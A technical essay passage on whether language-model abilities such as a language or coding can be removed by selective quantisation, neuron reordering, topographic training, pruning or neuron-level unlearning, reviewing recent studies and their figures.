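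Dettmers and colleagues found clearer clusters in some parts of LLaMA-65B. In several attention matrices, the weights most sensitive to rounding formed stripes 128 positions wide, each belonging to one attention head. The feed-forward blocks had no such stripes, and many of their sensitive weights were isolated. This makes sense because each head occupies a fixed run of neighbouring positions, so the weights of an important head lie together, whereas feed-forward neurons can be in any order.

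Importance is also different from selectivity. Huang and colleagues calculated their scores on English Wikipedia text, so a weight scores highly if the model relies on it for English. If a neuron's typical activation were 0.84 on Chinese and 0.12 on English, its weights in W_down would score about 2,400 times higher on a Chinese sample than on an English one, because the score depends on the fourth power of the activation. On English text the neuron would look unimportant, even if the model relied on it heavily for Chinese.

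Armstrong and colleagues left the very active neurons out of their masks, and the columns of those neurons tend to score highest for general importance. The two studies therefore describe largely different neurons. Important weights could be clustered even if the neurons for each language were scattered, so SliM-LLM's success does not make it easier to pick out a language by blocks of 128.

### Whole layers

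Choosing precision by layer is simpler for software, because programs such as vLLM only join matrices within the same layer. It is much less exact, since a layer contains thousands of neurons and an attention block. In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) asked whether most of the harm from rounding comes from a few layers.

They rounded nine open-weight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, to 4 bits with one scale per row. They then raised one layer at a time to 8 bits and measured how much accuracy this recovered across 22 tasks. Because 8-bit rounding does almost no harm, they used the accuracy gap between the 4-bit and 8-bit models as the total to recover.

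Repairing a few layers was usually not enough to recover most of the loss. On average, 20% of the layers had to be repaired to recover half of the loss, 49% to recover three quarters and 73% to recover nine tenths. Hu and Ramachandran added the most useful layers first, and they used the same questions to rank the layers and to test them. A developer who didn't know which layers helped most on those questions would need to repair more.

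They also tested three ways of predicting which layers would be worth repairing:

- They measured how far rounding had changed each task's pattern of attention-head activity, its "circuit". Tasks with larger changes lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38, but this fell to 0.05 after they accounted for the model and the type of task.
- They replaced activations to find where a model computes its answers, which pointed to the first and last layers. Raising both to 8 bits recovered no more than 13% of the loss in six of the nine models. Mistral-7B was the main exception, at 55.5%.
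- They looked at the spread of the weights in each layer and at the size of the rounding errors. The spread identified the best layer only in the Llama models, and the size of the errors did not help.

In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, raising the best layer to 8 bits recovered about 40% of the loss, raising the best two recovered 88%, and raising the best three recovered all of it. Those three layers accounted for only about 7% of the total rounding error in the weights, so the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. The loss was not as concentrated in a few layers in smaller Qwen models, so this result would have been hard to predict from them.

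Hu and Ramachandran then compared two ways of using an extra 0.146 bits per weight. The first replaced the single scale per row with a scale for every 128 weights throughout the model. The second raised the best layers to 8 bits, and the extra bits were usually enough for a little over one layer. In all eight models where they could make the comparison, the finer groups recovered more of the loss, by 21 to 52 percentage points. In Llama-3-8B, the finer groups recovered 78.8% and the 8-bit layers 44.7%.

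Even Qwen3-8B did better with finer groups, at 76.6% against 54.9%. However, its three best layers make up a twelfth of the model, so raising them all to 8 bits would add about 0.33 bits per weight. With a little over twice the budget, repairing layers would have recovered everything.

LeVi, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *You Had One Job*, are more optimistic about choosing precision by layer. They rank a model's layers using a few hundred examples of one task, keep the top quarter at 8 bits and round the rest to 4. One of their rankings favours layers whose activations vary in direction but are stable in size. For another, they add noise to each layer and measure how much the model's predictions change. On questions about code, mathematics and general knowledge, their models beat GPTQ, AWQ and SliM-LLM in most comparisons.

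These results are compatible with Hu and Ramachandran's. LeVi and colleagues already used groups of 128 throughout, and keeping a quarter of the layers at 8 bits raises the average from 4 bits to 5, nearly seven times the increase in Hu and Ramachandran's study. They also tried to preserve one task at a time, while Hu and Ramachandran averaged over 22, which could hide a task that depends on only a few layers.

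Neither study shows that a developer could remove an ability by rounding particular layers. That would require different abilities to depend on different layers, and rounding those layers would have to leave the model's other abilities intact. Hu and Ramachandran also state that they did not test protecting single weights, so their findings are not evidence against the approach of Xiao and colleagues. A layer that matters little as a whole can still contain a few thousand very important weights.

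### Storing scattered weights

Choosing precision weight by weight complicates how a model is stored and run. An ordinary file doesn't need to record each weight's position, because the order of the numbers gives it. Scattered 16-bit weights need a separate list. Dettmers and colleagues sort this list by row and then by column, and store each weight's value and column number at 16 bits each. They also store a running count for each row, which marks where the row begins in the list. In total, each protected weight takes between 32.03 and 32.1 bits.

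The processor then has to multiply by two kinds of matrix, a dense one with low precision and a sparse one with high precision. With the sparse multiplication built into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the smallest LLaMA model produced 27 tokens a second after a long prompt, compared with 46 before compression. Dettmers and colleagues wrote their own program for the sparse part, which raised the speed to 55. Compression can speed up text generation because the processor spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and a compressed model has less data to fetch.

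Blocks with different numbers of bits are easier to store. Huang and colleagues pack each block separately and add a 2-bit label that gives its precision. Since precision is uniform within each block and the block size, 128, is a power of two, the packed numbers fill the available space exactly. LLaMA-7B still ran more slowly with 2-bit SliM-LLM, at 61.2 tokens a second, than with plain 2-bit GPTQ (83.9) or without any rounding (69.2). Huang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to switching between precisions and to poor hardware support for 1-bit weights.

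A developer who wants to damage an ability could avoid these drawbacks, because coarse rounding doesn't require a special format. In an ordinary 4-bit file, the developer could restrict the chosen weights to four of the 16 levels, making them about as coarse as 2-bit weights, and use all 16 for the rest. The file would be no smaller than any other 4-bit file, but the model would run at the same speed, and the chosen weights could be anywhere in the matrix.

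## Placing similar neurons next to each other

Every block of 128 neurons, as stored in the three models, mixed selective neurons with others. A developer can reorder the neurons without changing what the model does, so this scattering is a much smaller obstacle than it seems. It is harder to change how specialised the neurons are.

### Why the order is arbitrary

A feed-forward block's output is the sum h_1 down_1 + ... + h_n down_n, which does not depend on the order of its terms. A developer can therefore reorder the neurons without changing the output by applying the same permutation to the rows of W_gate, the rows of W_up and the columns of W_down.

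In matrix notation, this uses a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list by P shuffles its entries, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ puts them back. The new matrices are P W_gate, P W_up and W_down Pᵀ. If h is the original list of activations, the proof takes two lines:

```
act(P W_gate x) * (P W_up x) = P (act(W_gate x) * (W_up x)) = P h
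(W_down Pᵀ)(P h) = W_down h
```

The first line holds because act and the entry-by-entry product treat each neuron separately, and the second holds because Pᵀ undoes P. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states the same result for SwiGLU and other gated designs.

Here is an example with three neurons and an output of two numbers:

| Neuron | Activation | Column of W_down | Contribution |
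|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | −1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The contributions add up to (1, 1). If neurons 1 and 3 respond to Chinese, storing the neurons in the order 1, 3, 2 puts them next to each other and gives the same total. All three matrices must use the new order. Reordering only the columns of W_down would multiply the activations of neurons 2 and 3 by each other's columns and give (2.5, −3.5).

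A neuron's number therefore identifies it only within one model file. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) points out that this affects any method that outputs a list of neuron numbers. A developer who reorders a model's neurons has to keep a record of the permutation, or an older list of neurons to delete will refer to the wrong ones.

### What sorting would do in Mistral-7B

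Armstrong and colleagues did not work out how much sorting would help, but this can be calculated from the model's dimensions. Each layer of Mistral-7B has 14,336 neurons, or 112 blocks of 128. A mask with 2% of the model's neurons has an average of 287 in each layer. The table compares random and sorted positions for the Chinese mask. Its figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment.

| In an average layer | Scattered | Sorted |
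|---|---|---|
| Blocks with at least one Chinese neuron | 104 | 3 |
| Chinese neurons in those blocks | 287 | 287 |
| Other neurons in those blocks | about 13,000 | 97 |

After sorting, two of the three blocks would contain only Chinese neurons. The third would contain 31 Chinese neurons and 97 others. The developer could choose those 97, and it would be sensible to pick the neurons with the next highest shares for Chinese.

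Real layers would differ from this average because the Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers and sorting can't move a neuron to another layer. The total would hardly change, though, because each layer needs at most one partly filled block. Mistral's 9,175 Chinese neurons would occupy between 72 and 103 of its 3,584 blocks, however they were spread over the layers. That is at most 3% of W_down, compared with 92% when 2% of the neurons are scattered evenly.

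The four masks barely overlap, so a developer could also sort all of them at once. The 1,147 masked neurons in an average layer would fit into nine blocks and leave 103 blocks free. The quantisation test that was meant to round only free blocks would then have had blocks to round. Keeping the nine blocks at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 would average about 5 bits per weight. The extra bit would bring little benefit, since rounding all of W_down to 4 bits did little harm. Sorting is more useful for damaging the selective neurons than for protecting them.

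Armstrong and colleagues suggest sorting neurons as future work, along with giving each neuron its own precision. They call both "weight-equivalent", which is true of sorting but not of changing precision, because that alters the weights. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attempt to sort neurons to remove a capability, though other researchers have reordered them to make models more accurate or faster.

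### Reordering for accuracy and speed

*PolyQ* (Oh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to what a developer would need. The method gives each input channel of a matrix its own precision of 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16 bits. In W_down, this gives each neuron its own precision.

The method starts with every channel at 2 bits. It estimates a channel's error by multiplying the squared rounding error of its weights by its average squared activation. Then it repeatedly upgrades the channel with the largest

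```
gain = (error now − error at the next precision) / extra bits
```

until the average reaches a chosen budget. The number of channels at each precision has to suit the processor, so the method adjusts these numbers slightly, for example to multiples of 32. Finally, it reorders the channels so that those with the same precision lie together, and the processor can handle each block with one fast routine.

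At an average of 3 bits, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 4.88, compared with 5.03 with SliM-LLM, 5.29 with AWQ and 5.75 with GPTQ. Reordering the feed-forward neurons adds no work while the model runs, because the new order is already built into W_gate and W_up. Reordering the token's main vector can add work, because many matrices read it, and if two of them need its entries in different orders, the program has to shuffle it in between. Oh and colleagues estimate that shuffling before every matrix would move 6.80 mebibytes of data per token in Llama-2-13B. Choosing orders that suit several matrices at once reduces this to 1.14 mebibytes.

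They compared the method's energy use and speed with AWQ's on three processors. It used 0.8% to 1.9% more energy per token. Their measurements show text generation about 8% slower on a laptop processor, although they conclude that throughput was within 2% of AWQ's.

A developer could borrow this design and choose the 2-bit channels by their selectivity for Chinese, but 2 bits might not do enough damage. Falcon-H1-3B had a perplexity of about 20 million with every channel at 2 bits, but only 8.67 at an average of 2.1 bits. At that average, no more than about a tenth of the channels can have had more than 2 bits, so the model tolerated 2-bit weights in most of its channels. The channels given more bits were the ones that mattered most on English text. Rounding the Chinese neurons to 2 bits might do far more harm on Chinese text, where they would be among the most active, but Oh and colleagues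 did not test this.

*SpikeDuet* (2026) reorders neurons by what they respond to, in order to speed up spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. It records which neurons are active together on the training data, places them side by side and then swaps neurons wherever it estimates that this would make the network run more efficiently. In a language model, the same procedure might group the neurons that respond to Chinese without anyone having to list the model's abilities in advance.

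Some common preparations for quantisation would undo the sorting. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) reports that most competitive 4-bit methods in research first apply a transformation that leaves the model's output unchanged. This is often a rotation, which replaces each coordinate with a mixture of many coordinates so that no single large value inflates a group's scale. Rotating the inputs of W_down would make each of its columns a mixture of neurons, so no group would belong to one ability. But Jokar found no such transformation in the 4-bit weights of leading mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their feed-forward weights for each token) released in 2025 and 2026. A sorted layout would therefore be compatible with how their developers stored the weights.

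### What sorting cannot mend

A neuron keeps all its functions when it is moved. If a developer sorted the code neurons into their own blocks and rounded those blocks until the model could no longer program, the model would probably get worse at mathematics too, as it did when Armstrong and colleagues masked those neurons. Sorting would help even less with school subjects, because a block of the top biology neurons would contain neurons only somewhat more active on biology than on law.

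The neurons in each layer can also be arranged in only one order. Languages can still have separate blocks, because their sets of neurons barely overlap. When abilities overlap more, a developer can remove any one of them separately only if all the neurons in each block serve the same combination of abilities. Two abilities allow four combinations (both, neither, or either one alone), but ten allow 1,024, and a layer of Mistral-7B has only 112 blocks. Many combinations would have few or no neurons, but those with only a few would still have to share blocks with others.

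Sorting neurons by language to make removal easier could make rounding less accurate. *LoopQuant* (2026), a method for models that pass their data through the same layers several times, groups channels whose values have similar ranges so that they can share one scale. Two neurons used for Chinese need not have similar ranges, so one scale may not suit both.

### Training units into position

Researchers can also train a model so that units with similar responses end up close together. This is called topographic training, after the maps in the brain's cortex, where neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) contrasts it with rearranging a finished model, which leaves the model's internal representations unchanged. Topographic training can change those representations, so it might also make neurons more specialised.

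Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small language model with 12 layers in this way. They placed the 784 numbers that each attention or feed-forward block outputs on a grid of 28 by 28. These units are entries of a block's output, whereas the neurons in the masking experiments lie inside the feed-forward block. The training added a second term to the usual loss:

```
spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, d))
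total loss   = task loss + α × (sum of the spatial losses)
```

For every pair of units in a small neighbourhood, r contains the correlation between their activations and d contains the inverse of their distance on the grid. The spatial loss is low when the activations of close units are more correlated than those of distant units. The weight α was 2.5. Lower values produced too little clustering, and higher ones harmed the model's performance.

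To measure the result, the researchers used Moran's I, a statistic from geography:

```
I = (N / W) × (sum over all pairs of w_ij (x_i − m)(x_j − m)) / (sum of (x_i − m)²)
```

N is the number of units, x_i is the value at position i (here, how strongly a unit prefers verbs to nouns), and m is the mean of these values. The weight w_ij is 1 if i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. Neighbours on the same side of the mean raise I, and neighbours on opposite sides lower it. For a row of eight units with the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, I is 0.71. If the ones and zeros alternate, I is −1. For a large random arrangement, I is near 0.

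For the preference between verbs and nouns, the value of I was 0.48 in the topographic model and 0.11 in the same model trained without the spatial loss. Rathi and colleagues also averaged each unit with its neighbours to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scan, and this raised the values to 0.81 and 0.60. This smoothing makes neighbours more alike whatever the model has learned, so high values of I from smoothed maps are weak evidence of clustering without a comparison model.

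Armstrong and colleagues could also have used Moran's I to test whether language neurons are scattered at random. They could have calculated it from each neuron's share for Chinese, counting neurons next to each other in the file as neighbours.

The topographic model's loss on new text was 3.075 nats, compared with 2.966 without the spatial term, so its perplexity was about 12% higher. This increase is larger than in any of the three models when Armstrong and colleagues rounded W_down to 4 bits. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar, fell from 76% to 71%, while the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 65 to 68 after fine-tuning. Rathi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as virtually nil, which understates the increase in loss.

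Deb and colleagues apply their loss to the incoming weights of feed-forward neurons, so their method does affect the neurons themselves. They arrange a layer's neurons on a grid, blur the grid of weights and train the model to keep the original close to the blurred copy. This gives neighbouring neurons similar incoming weights. Small language models trained this way scored close to ordinary ones on BLiMP, although the researchers expect performance to suffer if this loss is weighted too heavily.

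Neighbouring neurons also seem to have become partly redundant. In strongly topographic models, Deb and colleagues could shrink the affected weight matrices by 80% and largely maintain performance. This redundancy could make a capability harder to remove, because if a developer deleted most of a cluster, similar neurons at its edge might still perform part of its function.

### Clusters in a larger model

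*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts text, images, sound and video. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, has two extra matrices after each layer, one that maps the layer's output onto a flat sheet and one that maps it back. The first matrix starts close to the identity, so the model initially behaves almost as before. The sheets of successive layers lie side by side, so clusters can extend over several layers. Each unit on the sheet is a learned mixture of a layer's outputs, which makes it closer to a direction than to a neuron.

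They fine-tuned the model on 4,364 videos with captions that the original model had written, adding a spatial loss similar to TopoLM's with a weight of 20. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy on the same data without the spatial loss.

Comparing responses to pairs of categories, such as faces and objects, revealed selective units in both Topo-Omni and the comparison model, in similar numbers and of similar strength. These units formed large, contiguous clusters in Topo-Omni but were scattered in a "salt-and-pepper pattern" in the comparison model. A version of Moran's I that counts only the areas around significant units was higher in Topo-Omni for every category. Both models' maps had been smoothed, so smoothing alone does not explain the difference.

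The advantage was much smaller for language, arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the categories most like the abilities a developer might remove from a language model. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to their training data, because they trained the sheet on video and sound but tested these three categories with text.

In the part of the model that processes images, they then suppressed the 10% of units most selective for faces. The model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unaffected. Suppressing the units for one of those other categories left face identification almost intact.

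The researchers calculated the difference between each unit's average activation on faces and on everything else, then subtracted a multiple of it. Suppose a unit's average activation is 0.9 on faces and 0.2 on other images. Subtracting the difference of 0.7 once brings its response to a typical face down to its usual level for other images, and subtracting more pushes it below that level. The method therefore does more than remove a unit's contribution, as ordinary ablation would, so its effects are not directly comparable with those of masking.

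The clean result also did not depend on the layout. The researchers chose the units by their responses, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar interventions work in models without topographic training. Clusters would matter more to a developer whose tools can act only on whole regions, such as group quantisation.

The spatial loss did not measurably reduce accuracy on OmniBench, a set of questions that combine images, sound and text. Topo-Omni answered 43.78% correctly, the copy without the spatial loss 43.70% and the original model 43.35%. OmniBench is a poor test of abilities such as coding or mathematics. The fine-tuning was also brief and designed to keep the model's answers close to the original's, whereas Rathi and colleagues trained from scratch and saw a clear drop in performance.

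### Position and purity

A neuron's position is where it lies among the others, and its purity is how specialised it is. Shuffling the neurons in a layer distinguishes measures of position from measures of purity. It changes Moran's I and the number of blocks that contain a Chinese neuron, but does not change any neuron's share for Chinese. In Topo-Omni, the selective units were about as numerous and as strong as in the comparison model, which suggests that training for layout mainly changed their position.

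Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) tested this more directly in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained small vision transformers to sort images into 100 classes, with a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring units. They measured purity from the entropy H of a unit's activity over the classes:

```
purity = (H_max − H) / H_max
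```

A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active on all 100 classes scores 0. The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest penalty, which was not a significant difference. A unit equally active on about 34 classes would score about the same.

The penalty made the model's output depend more on each class's most active units, even though those units were no more exclusive to the class. For each of 20 classes, the researchers took the 16 units that responded most strongly to it and copied their activations from an image of that class into the model while it processed another image. Without the penalty, this changed the model's output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. With the penalty, it changed the output 2.79 times as much.

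Ranka and colleagues describe these units as clusters, but they chose the units by activity, and the penalty brought them only 6.1% closer together. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. The larger effect is highly significant when all 60 combinations of class and training run are counted as independent, but the evidence is weaker when only the three runs are compared (p = 0.082). The study covered only image models and units in the attention blocks, so feed-forward neurons in a language model might behave differently.

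If topographic training changes only the position of neurons, a developer who wants pure groups in W_down has little reason to use it, because sorting the neurons of a finished model achieves exactly the same thing without training or loss of accuracy. The neurons for Chinese are already quite specialised, so sorting may be enough. For code and mathematics, a developer would have to change what the neurons learn, for example by assigning some of them to a topic before training.

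## Skills that have no neurons of their own

Sorting neurons can't separate skills that share them. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) wanted to keep one skill and discard the rest. They looked for shared neurons, first in small networks trained on an artificial task and then in a language model with about a billion weights.

### More features than neurons

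One possible reason that skills share neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. In the usual picture, each feature has its own direction, and the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles.

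In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, each as a direction pointing to a different corner of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with a value of 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, along either neighbour's gives 0.31, and along the other two gives −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting a small threshold and setting negative results to zero. But if two non-neighbouring features are present together, each reads as only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads as 0.62. Superposition therefore works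 best when features rarely occur together.

Deleting either of the two numbers would damage at least four of the five features, and swapping their order would change nothing. Larger models may benefit from sharing numbers between features in this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that toy models with strong superposition reached lower losses than those with weak superposition, and suggests that weak superposition may be less relevant to large language models. However, Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their own toy models to real networks.

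A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features can be at right angles and still be mixed across neurons. With two neurons, for example, one feature might raise both activations while another raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles. A developer could cleanly remove one feature by removing its direction, but not by deleting a neuron.

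### Two families of parity problems

Michaud and colleagues built their artificial task from parities. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Each input starts with control bits, which determine which of the remaining task bits count. Here is a small example in which each control bit selects three task bits:

```
task bits:  101 001 110

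control bits 100:  parity of 101          = 0
control bits 010:  parity of 001          = 1
control bits 111:  parity of 101 001 110  = 1
```

The pruning experiments used 18 task bits and six control bits, divided into two families of three control bits each. The networks learned each three-bit problem separately. For each family, they also learned one combined problem, which requires computing the parity of nine bits.

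Training on the simple problems makes the combined ones much easier to learn. In a harder version, where the combined problem used 16 of 64 task bits, 27 of 40 networks learned it when their training included the simple problems. None of 40 networks trained only on the combined problem learned it, even after two billion examples. A developer who wants a narrow model may therefore have to train a broad one and then cut it down.

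To keep the first family's combined problem, the researchers gave each neuron a score:

```
score = |average error with the neuron − average error without it|
```

They deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first, then trained the pruned network on the combined problem for another 1,000 steps. They reasoned that 1,000 steps was too few to learn the problem from scratch, so any network that recovered must have kept part of the mechanism.

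They pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the first family. Brief training could then often restore part of the second family too, but in some networks the same procedure removed the second family permanently. The researchers tried five widths and five random seeds, which set a network's starting weights, and the results varied widely between runs. Some neurons had high scores on most of the problems in both families.

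Ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep the two families apart, so these networks could share neurons even if they had room for separate ones. The scoring also let shared neurons survive more easily, because it measured only their importance to the first family. A ratio like the one Pochinkov and Schoots used might have removed more of the second family, though probably while harming the first somewhat. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might do better.

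### A penalty on whole neurons

They then tried to reorganise the networks before pruning them. They trained each network further on the first family's combined problem, adding a penalty called group lasso to the error:

```
length of a neuron = square root of the sum of its squared weights
total loss         = error + λ × (sum of the lengths of all neurons)
```

A neuron's weights here include its incoming weights, its outgoing weights and its bias, a constant added to its input. The penalty favours putting weights in as few neurons as possible. Suppose two neurons have two weights each. If their weights are (3, 4) and (0, 0), the lengths of the two weight vectors add up to 5. If their weights are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the lengths add up to 7. A penalty based on the sum of absolute weights or the sum of squared weights would be the same for both arrangements.

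Group lasso can also shrink a neuron all the way to zero. Shortening a neuron by 0.01 reduces the penalty by 0.01 × λ, however short the neuron already is. With a penalty on squared length, the reduction would get smaller as the neuron got shorter, so small weights would tend to remain. Under group lasso, a neuron survives only if shortening it would raise the error by more than it would lower the penalty. The training examples came only from the first family, so a neuron used only for the second could shrink without raising the training error.

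The researchers used a λ of 0.001 and trained for 10,000 steps. Afterwards they could prune the network further without losing the first family, and they could not recover the second family at any level of pruning.

They compared their network with the original, so it is unclear how much of the forgetting came from the penalty and how much from 10,000 steps of training on one family. The method also tends to remove everything that the training examples do not use, so a developer who wanted to remove only coding would need examples of every other ability worth keeping.

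### Random pruning of a language model

Michaud and colleagues next tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a specialist at predicting Python documents. Testing every neuron separately would have taken too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect by adding up the weight-times-gradient values for its weights. On a logarithmic scale, these estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects.

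They also removed entries from the main vector that passes through the layers, along with all the weights that read or write those entries. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects of these removals was only 0.05, so the estimates were almost useless for choosing which entries to remove.

In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the main vector's entries, choosing them either by lowest estimated importance for Python or at random. The targeted version was better at first, but further training on Python closed the gap. At step 5,365 the targeted version returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3 nats, and the random version was at 1.301. They concluded that the features needed for Python did not seem to lie in a separate set of neurons, "at least that attribution pruning identifies".

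This result has two possible explanations. Python ability may be spread so widely that almost any half of the neurons contains enough of it, or some neurons may matter much more than others but retraining can rebuild what random deletion destroys. The targeted version's early lead suggests that the neurons were not interchangeable before retraining.

The pruned models also may not have fully recovered, even though they matched the original's loss. The original had received no extra Python training and might have improved with it.

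Group lasso made Llama easier to prune but slightly increased its loss, and pruning the original model and then retraining it seemed more efficient. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted Python, so they did not show whether either the penalty or pruning erased other abilities. The penalty had done so in the parity networks.

### Why other experiments found a difference

Pochinkov and Schoots, Kum and colleagues, and Armstrong and colleagues all damaged coding ability selectively, which seems to conflict with this result. Retraining could explain most of the apparent conflict. These three groups measured the damage without retraining the model afterwards, and Michaud and colleagues also found that the choice of neurons mattered when they did not retrain.

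Retraining may not always erase the difference. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned attention heads and neurons from Llama models and retrained them. Using mathematics problems to choose which parts to keep preserved mathematical ability better than using general text, even after retraining. But they retrained on only 1.5 million tokens from each dataset, so a longer run might have closed the gap, and they did not include random pruning.

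The apparent damage from pruning also depends on what is measured. When Salim and colleagues pruned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B, its score for following instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its ability to predict ordinary text declined only after much heavier pruning. Two models with the same loss on Python documents could therefore differ in how well they write a program on request. Kum and colleagues tested whether programs worked, unlike Michaud and colleagues.

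Keeping an ability is also harder than breaking it. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of attention heads, measured a model's score each time, and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed. Switching off the five most important coding heads in Qwen2.5-3B lowered its score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, by 49.0 points, and its average on general tests by only 1.8. Yet in preliminary experiments, models that kept the heads for a task but lost most of the others did poorly at that task.

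An ability can depend on a few specialised parts and still need many shared ones. Bair and colleagues found some attention heads that nearly every ability depended on. Switching off one of these in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's mathematics score by 81.3 points, its coding score by 63.4 and its general average by 37.9. They excluded such heads from their targeted sets.

The difference in aim can't be the whole explanation, because pruning was still selective when Pochinkov and Schoots reversed their experiment to keep the model's coding ability and remove its ability on general text.

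The model may also have mattered. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing five coding heads lowered the MBPP score by only 6.9 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that abilities are more localised in larger models, but their coding results do not show this consistently, since the smallest of the Qwen models lost the most. Training methods may matter too. Pochinkov and Schoots noted that the apparent benefit of dropout fits earlier evidence that it suppresses superposition.

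Python may also be too narrow a target, because code in general could have neurons of its own even if Python has few. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* reports neurons for single programming languages and a distinct set that matters for writing code in general. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found that neurons specific to C# or Java were hard to identify because these languages align closely with several others.

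### When only the test format has its own heads

Bair and colleagues also searched for heads that support hazardous knowledge, using WMDP, a multiple-choice test covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found no set of heads whose removal lowered the scores by much, and the heads they found for the three subjects overlapped.

In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the loss in all three subjects. But removing them also severely lowered scores on MMLU, which uses the same question format. In one experiment, removing a single head reduced both WMDP and MMLU scores to about the level of guessing but left the average on three other tests largely unchanged. The researchers suggest that these heads help with multiple-choice questions that test knowledge.

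A developer who checked only WMDP and those three tests might think that the hazardous knowledge was gone and everything else was intact, but the model might still explain the same facts in ordinary conversation.

### An experiment that could settle it

In a direct test, researchers would rank one model's neurons by how much more they matter for code than for other text. They would remove the most code-selective neurons from one copy of the model, and the same number of random neurons, matched by layer and typical activity, from each of several other copies. They would then give every copy the same retraining on code and measure its coding, mathematics and general language skills at regular intervals.

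The coding test would have to check whether programs work, because a model may produce text resembling Python without having relearned programming. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies whether networks can recover suppressed features, similarly argues that a recovered feature detector must distinguish inputs that contain the feature from those that don't, not just produce a higher output.

If the copy without code-selective neurons took much longer to relearn programming than the others, deleting those neurons would offer some lasting protection. If all the copies recovered equally fast, the choice of which neurons to delete would make little difference to anyone able to retrain the model.

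Retraining further copies on ordinary text with all code removed would help explain the result. Such text teaches little about programming, so if a copy regained its coding ability, much of that ability must have survived in the remaining neurons. If only training on code restored it, that training probably rebuilt what the deletion had destroyed.

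## Removing a skill without deleting whole neurons

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does. If a neuron helps with both code and arithmetic, a developer who wants to remove the coding skill could instead change the neuron's value only when the model is writing code, or make a small change across many neurons that affects code more than arithmetic. Researchers tried several versions of these approaches in 2025 and 2026. Some change the model's weights, while others need extra software that monitors the model as it runs.

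### Adjusting a neuron only on some inputs

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, looked at neurons in Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, while it solved mathematics and Python problems. Two responded strongly to programming keywords and operators, but also to numbers. Deleting them would probably harm arithmetic, so Li and colleagues designed Neuron Adjust, which changes a neuron's value only when the value looks typical of the unwanted skill.

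It works on the number that enters the activation function, which is gate_j · x in a gated block:

1. Run the model on the forget data and the retain data. For each neuron, record the mean and standard deviation of this number on both (μ_f and σ_f, μ_r and σ_r).
2. Select the neurons whose mean is highest on the forget data relative to the retain data. Li and colleagues took the top 0.5%, 1.5% or 3%, and 5% for languages.
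3. While the model runs, compare each selected neuron's value v with two bell curves that have these means and standard deviations. Let p_f and p_r be the heights of the curves at v.
4. If p_r is at least as large as p_f, leave the value alone. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), replace it with

```
new v = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) / σ_f
```

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on code, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on mathematics. A value of 2.5 is one standard deviation above the mean for code but 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for mathematics, so the method replaces it about 97% of the time. The new value is −1, one standard deviation below the mean for mathematics. Li and colleagues intended the minus sign in the formula, which flips the value to the other side of the mean, as an extra penalty. A value of 0.3 would stay the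 same.

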